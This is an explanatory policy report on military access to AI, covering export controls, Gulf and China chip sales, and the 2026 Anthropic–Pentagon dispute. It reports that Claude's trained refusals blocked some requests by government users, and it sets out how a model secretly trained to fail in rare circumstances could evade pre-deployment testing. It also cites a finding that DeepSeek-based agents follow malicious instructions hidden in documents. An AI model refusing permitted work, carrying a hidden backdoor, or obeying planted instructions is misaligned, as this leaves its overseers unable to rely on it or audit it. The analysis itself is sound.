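The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. On one of its tests, a set of 70 tasks from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight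 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### What a lag means for an armed force

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the online forum *LessWrong*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, or on very similar ones, even without meaning to. A ministry's intelligence reports are more like a private test, because no developer has seen them.

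Apart from the cyber tests, few benchmarks resemble military work. One that is somewhat relevant to reading images uses questions about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on it, but the results are weak evidence of how well a model recognises a camouflaged vehicle.

For some jobs, though, a lag matters very little. Once a model summarises supply reports well enough, a better one may save an officer only a few minutes. Even in cyber operations, where the two sides compete directly, an older model can be dangerous. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender with a better model would still have to get its fixes to users before attackers exploited the flaws.

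Armed forces add further delay by running security checks on each new version of an air-gapped model. If those checks take longer than 93 days, a ministry may be using a closed model no better than one that anyone can download. The open model would need checks too, and a ministry might reasonably spend longer on weights from a rival country. The important lag is between the versions that two forces actually use, and nobody outside those forces can measure it.

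### What it takes to run an open model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they fill 3 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 38 H100s, or 19 if the ministry compressed each number to half a byte. The model also needs memory for the documents it is reading, and serving thousands of users at once would take many more chips.

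A defence ministry could afford this, and the small-order allowance in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would easily have covered a single copy. Serving a large public takes much more computing capacity, and even the developer can run short. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own hardware.

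Much of that hardware is American. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. If a ministry ran Kimi in an American company's data centre, that company could switch off the machines, even though Moonshot could not withdraw the model.

### Government computers and secret work

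Public owners held 15 percent of known performance in 2025, but that share includes universities and civilian laboratories, so it is a poor guide to what armed forces have. Some computers used for classified work are well known, including El Capitan, which is used for work on nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so it has less than a quarter of the computing power that Colossus had in March 2025. Its public specifications don't show how much of its time goes to AI and how much to conventional simulations.

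Governments can also rent computing power. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, at security levels up to top secret. It planned almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of that year. Amazon gave one total for classified and unclassified work. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its data would list chips reserved for intelligence agencies or the military as Amazon's.

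The US government publishes its total intelligence budget without a breakdown, so outsiders cannot work out how many AI chips the agencies use. Estimates for China have a similar gap, because Epoch's category covers companies based there and does not measure how many chips the Chinese state or its armed forces own.

A very large cluster would be hard to hide, though. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households use, and a site like that needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A few hundred chips in an existing military building would be much less conspicuous and could run several copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

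## 2025–2026: Chip sales by negotiation, and China's own controls

The Trump administration inherited the AI Diffusion Rule and its national caps on chip imports. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier partners. Industry and allied governments had protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). President Trump also preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. He was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the Commerce Department's announcement, and two days later he announced a chip agreement in Abu Dhabi.

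The promised replacement took 18 months. The department sent a draft to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce the old rule also legally counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until the department submitted it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

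Exporters were also unsure which rules still applied. Since 2023 they had needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but the Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement to a different section of the regulations. Officials first confirmed that it was still in force in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. Nobody has published how many chips went to such companies in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance let data centres keep using those chips.

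The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. It also removed closed model weights from the export control list.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, so Washington had something to trade.

In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president announced a campus of data centres that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about 17 times as much as Colossus drew in March 2025. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building it. Under the preliminary terms that officials described to reporters, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would install the rest in data centres they run there. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. In return, the Emirates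 promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

Saudi Arabia buys its chips through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain's first order from Nvidia was for 18,000 chips, with plans for several hundred thousand over five years.

The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That was far below the announced totals, but more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed each country over three years. The approvals came the same week the Saudi crown prince visited Washington and raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

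The department attached strict security and reporting requirements to the approvals but did not publish the requirements in full. The Emirates also promised to align their security regulations with America's and to stop chips from reaching other countries. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments to win American trust, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024 under assurances that both governments backed. Outsiders can't check how well the safeguards work.

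Either state could shut down the American-run data centres. The Emirates could cut the power or send in the police, and Washington could order the operators to stop. Washington has no operator to command in G42's own data centres. It could block new chips, spare parts and software updates, but the installed machines would keep running. If the reported split holds, Washington could quickly shut down about four-fifths of the chips, and the Emirates could not easily run those machines alone after seizing them.

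### Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, the chip it had designed for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, during trade talks with China, the administration decided to allow H20 sales. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, largely because Beijing was discouraging purchases.

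Trump said in December that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, under several conditions. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the sale must comply with the controls on military users. An American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the United States.

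Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing became the main obstacle. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first batches reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

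By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The American export rule may explain why. It still presumed refusal for Chinese-owned buyers in most places outside China, but it treats Hong Kong as part of China. Chips could therefore be held there under the rule without entering the mainland.

Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At around $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s, so either the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is too high or most of them had not yet counted as sales. If the estimate is right, those chips would add almost a third to China's computing power.

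### What a government can get for a licence

A presumption of refusal makes each exception valuable, and officials have wide discretion over who gets one. American export control law exempts these decisions from the usual public notice requirements and from most court review, so a company that dislikes the terms can do little except give up the sale.

The government had trouble collecting revenue through the 15 percent arrangement. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so the arrangement was open to challenge. For the H200, the administration used a 25 percent import tariff instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must enter the United States for testing, and the government charges the tariff when they arrive.

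Washington obtained investment from its negotiations in the Gulf, and a political concession from China in return for suspending an export control. In September 2025 it had extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which closed a loophole that let them avoid the restrictions through new subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended a new set of controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

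Such bargains make it harder to tell which controls a government considers essential, because a 25 percent tariff does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China. An ally with a licence also cannot be sure what Washington might ask for at renewal.

In August 2025 Washington agreed to convert $8.9 billion in grants into just under 10 percent of Intel, the only American-owned company still trying to make the most advanced processors. About $3.2 billion of this came from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has little say over daily operations. However, it can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. The stake helps keep a possible military supplier in American hands, and it gives the government a financial interest in a company whose exports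 it regulates.

### Do the sales preserve dependence or strengthen China's forces?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that abandoning China was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The argument is that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei loses customers and Washington keeps the option of withholding them. Huang also said that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

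Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, and Huawei makes far too few to replace them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but would not change China's drive to build its own chips. Beijing's import limits support the conclusion about China's drive. Because of those limits, Chinese companies could not buy as many chips as they wanted, so the sales were not a proper test of Huang's argument.

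John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, says the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Chinese military patents and tenders from 2025 mention Nvidia chips, including the banned A100. These documents are good evidence that China's armed forces want the chips, but they do not show how many the forces have or whether they bought them before the controls.

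A military can run a large model on a few hundred chips, and smugglers have brought many times that number into China. Even a complete ban would probably not stop the Chinese military from running models it already has. Large legal sales matter more because they help Chinese companies train better models, which the military can then use.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because developers are doing more with less hardware and the grey market is growing faster than enforcement. But the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that buyers still wanted the hardware.

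### Military-civil fusion

American officials often cite China's policy of military-civil fusion to justify the controls. The policy aims to make the armed forces, companies and universities share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy and in 2017 set up a commission under his leadership to direct it.

The policy does not oblige every company to work for the army. Legal compulsion comes from the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and from mobilisation law, which lets the state requisition civilian resources. Most cooperation happens through subsidies, joint laboratories and contracts. Private companies have long complained that secrecy rules and well-connected state-owned groups keep them out of military work.

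They may be making progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined almost 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The top winners were still state-owned defence groups and research institutes, but most of the regular suppliers were newer companies without obvious state ownership. Published notices leave out secret contracts, so they may understate either group's share.

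Military buyers also sought models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, in tenders from 2025. Since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, these tenders are weak evidence that the company cooperated. They do show that military-civil fusion matters less for open-weight models, which an army can use without the developer's help.

The United States has comparable powers, as Hegseth showed when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But Anthropic could sue the government in open court, which a Chinese company could hardly do over an intelligence request.

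### Beijing's own controls

China began to restrict its companies' use of American chips soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained functions that could track it or shut it down, and Nvidia said it did not. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and in November officials told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Beijing accepted a shortage of computing power in return for less exposure to Washington and more customers for Huawei. The small H200 deliveries of 2026, about 10,000 chips for each of the largest companies, suggest a compromise.

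China's strongest source of leverage over other countries is rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and aircraft. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some foreign car factories ran short within two months.

In October Beijing announced rules much like the American ones for chips. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. Officials would normally refuse licences for sales to foreign armed forces, and decide case by case on those for materials used in advanced chips or in AI research with military potential. China suspended these rules in the November bargain but kept the April licensing system, so it could still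 slow deliveries. The Pentagon had already bought a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth miner, but new refineries and magnet factories take years to build.

Publishing open-weight models gives China a different kind of influence. China cannot suddenly cut off foreign developers from weights they have already downloaded, but those developers build their tools around a model, expect the next version from the same company, and may choose Chinese chips if the model runs well on them. The Chinese government has encouraged open release since at least 2025.

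Open release can also spread Beijing's views. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. It also found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The second result worries a ministry more, because an enemy could plant such instructions in documents. CAISI belongs to a government that wants people to use American models, so its choice of tests deserves some caution.

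### Rented chips and location checks

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November 2026 because the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to the data centre instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to Chinese-owned companies. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

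The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk of smuggling there. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean one. The Diffusion Rule had also given American operators this advantage. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, so allies still face different rules even though the tiers have ended.

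Smuggling continues despite stronger enforcement, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that American officials have hidden trackers in some shipments. However, a tracker in a box can't locate the chips once someone unpacks them.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to equip chips with a way to check whether they have been diverted. One option is to time a chip's reply to a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 8 milliseconds, the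 chip is within 800 kilometres, and so outside China. A late reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because busy networks also cause delays.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, since either an American or a Chinese company could be using a chip in Singapore. Tracking proposals also strengthen Beijing's case for avoiding American chips.

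In November 2026 negotiators were considering the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, describes a committee version from March that let the Commerce Department choose among signal checks, on-site audits and other methods, and gave it up to a year to impose them. Rehman complains that audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

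That version covered chips exported to any country, including allies. A defence ministry's air-gapped computers cannot respond to a signal from outside, so the ministry might have to let inspectors into a classified site instead.

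## 2026: The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

For most of 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what an American company may refuse its own government. Export controls, which let Washington decide which foreigners get American chips, do not settle that question. The dispute began as a contract negotiation and went to two federal courts, which issued opposing rulings within a month of each other.

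### How Claude reached classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, which already had approval to sell services to the government. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, again on partners' platforms. In July its AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

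Anthropic's rules were looser for the military than for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike itself.

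### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he objected to the word "lawful". He thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

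Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. The first was a meeting on 4 December where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic was apparently offering flexibility, although a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's reply. Michael concluded that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military decisions.

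Later, during a military operation, an Anthropic executive raised the use of Claude with a company that supplied software for the operation. The government's records do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

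On 24 February Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. By her account, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

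A government might worry about a company because it is both indispensable and unreliable, but Hegseth's two remedies conflicted. One would have compelled Anthropic to keep Claude in military systems, and the other would have removed it. It is also unclear how much the Act could have achieved. An order could have overridden the contract terms immediately, but training a model to stop refusing certain requests requires skilled engineers, who might not have cooperated.

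Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The break, and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered even work unrelated to defence.

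OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, shortly before the United States went to war with Iran. The Pentagon got a replacement without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. In a memo to his staff that The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". A safety layer is presumably software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. If OpenAI's layer can block a request, it restricts the military more directly than the monitoring in Claude Gov, which cannot block requests. Some employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

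Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the announcements meant for them.

On 2 March Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but no agreement followed. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

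### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had used two separate statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a defence bill for 2011. Congress worried that a global electronics industry would let hostile powers plant faulty or malicious parts in military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too.

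| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation of information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the alternatives considered | To the supplier in advance, with a chance to respond; in urgent cases, afterwards |
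| Effect | Excludes the supplier from national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Lets the agency bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it |
| Court | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

Neither statute goes as far as Hegseth's post. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the § 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for other customers. They could also use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told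 them not to. The government eventually conceded that no law supported a ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

Those assurances concerned § 3252. MeriTalk reported that the § 4713 designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers might therefore have to keep Claude out of its defence work, or drop it altogether to be safe. That is the main reason the designation worried Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million agreement. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

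### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled against most of them. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech.

In such a case the company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his post. But the two prohibitions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, while officials praised Claude and granted the company security clearances.

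The government replied that it would have acted against Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Lin thought the government's lawyers had undermined this argument by telling her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the government's real fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed it.

She also held that § 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. She read the law as concerning covert acts by an adversary, not a company openly stating its terms. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

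The Pentagon also skipped steps. It told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Its rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Anthropic got no chance to answer the allegations before the designation took effect. With that chance, it could have corrected the central mistake, the claim in Michael's memorandum that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Michael repeated the claim in his statement to the court on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

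Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. But she objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. In their order, published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they recognised that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

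At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas suggested that, even setting aside the fear of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government reported.

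The judges divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas, in a majority opinion that Rao joined, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a security risk under § 4713. He gave three main grounds: Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the disagreement over Claude's use in a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

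On free speech, Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company, but he denied that the advocacy had caused the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large agreement. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and they acted only when he refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which Katsas described Hegseth's insults as flourishes around a contractual complaint.

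The majority also found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The statute lets an agency give notice after it acts in urgent national security cases. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but did not see the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, so she did not reach the free speech question. In her view, a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

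The courts disagree partly because the statutes they applied are worded differently. "Any person" describes Anthropic much more easily than "an adversary" does, and "manipulate" can cover more than "subvert". Lin was also judging a presidential order and a boycott that were not before the D.C. Circuit. Those broader measures are the best evidence of a wish to punish Anthropic, because a loss of confidence in Claude would not explain why a defence contractor should stop using it for unrelated work.

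The record does not clearly favour either court's view of the motive for the designation. The Pentagon had tolerated both Anthropic's advocacy, as Katsas rightly notes, and the prohibitions, as Lin rightly notes, for two years. The contract dispute and the public quarrel then came to a head in the same few weeks. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid the designation through the contract, while Michael's memorandum supports Lin's because it named the company's public statements as a reason for the higher risk.

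### What a supplier controls after installation

Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude once it is on a classified network. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a prompt or change an answer.

If an officer had asked Claude Gov to help with mass surveillance, Anthropic would not have known unless somebody told it, and its only remedy would then have been a legal complaint.

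Katsas was concerned with a different form of control, which a supplier exercises before delivery. During training, Anthropic teaches Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a set of written principles that the company calls a constitution. These tendencies stay in the model's weights after installation, so the model could decline a soldier's legitimate request.

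That risk is real, but there is little evidence that it had affected the military. The refusals that Lin's order describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. Outside the contract talks, Anthropic's government customers had reported only good performance from Claude, according to testimony that the government did not contest.

Testing before approval reduces the risk further, since the testers work without Anthropic's supervision and use prompts like those that soldiers will write. They can detect a model that often refuses to plan a strike, but detecting one that somebody has secretly trained to fail only in rare circumstances is much harder, because they would have to guess the circumstances. Government lawyers came to emphasise this kind of "poisoned" update. They had no evidence that Anthropic had made one or planned to, and they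 conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Replacing Claude with OpenAI's models leaves the same technical problem.

Anthropic also kept control over whether to supply a new version of its model, though the Pentagon decides when to install it.

### Can a military depend on a supplier that sets limits?

Acting attorney general Todd Blanche made the government's case after the April order, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

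There are good reasons for the principle. Officers plan around their tools, so they need to know in advance what those tools will do. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Elon Musk's reported decision to cut Starlink service near Kherson also shows that the head of a company may interfere in a battle. But Musk could do so because Starlink is a live service. Anthropic had no comparable way to cut off service, and by all accounts it never tried to stop an operation.

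The stronger concern is that Anthropic might have added prohibitions or withheld a better model once the Pentagon relied on it. Any supplier can do this when a contract ends, as Google did with Project Maven. A buyer can protect itself by negotiating a longer contract or keeping a second supplier ready. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon brought forward the loss it feared, although at a time it chose and with OpenAI available.

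The Pentagon kept Claude in its systems for months during a war, which suggests that it saw the danger as manageable. It may still have considered the danger serious, since removing a tool suddenly can be more dangerous than using it a little longer. The government's interest in Anthropic's next product is harder to explain. In April, after the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. An agency that believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would have had little reason to adopt another of the company's models.

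All this supports buying from another company. It gives much less support to the formal finding that Anthropic was a security risk, a step that also restricted what other companies could use.

### How far the power reaches

Anthropic argues that a seller may decline some uses of its product, and that a government able to punish it for declining has power with no clear limit. The first claim is hardly controversial. Hegseth could have let the agreement lapse, and Amodei had offered to help.

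The second half is partly wrong because the power is limited. The government conceded that it could not forbid all business with Anthropic. Section 4713 covers information technology that an agency buys directly or through contractors, and the agency must make written findings that a court can review.

It is much harder to say how small a restriction must be before it no longer counts as a risk. Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains limits into its model, but every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company enforced them against an Israeli intelligence unit. If the Pentagon said it was essential to remove such a term and Microsoft refused, the department could make much the same case against Microsoft. The incident during the military operation narrows the precedent only a little,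 because a question from one executive is an easy condition to meet.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of technology companies, many of which sell to the government and want to limit the grounds on which it can stop buying from them. Lin was also troubled by how far the government's reasoning might go. She asked its lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

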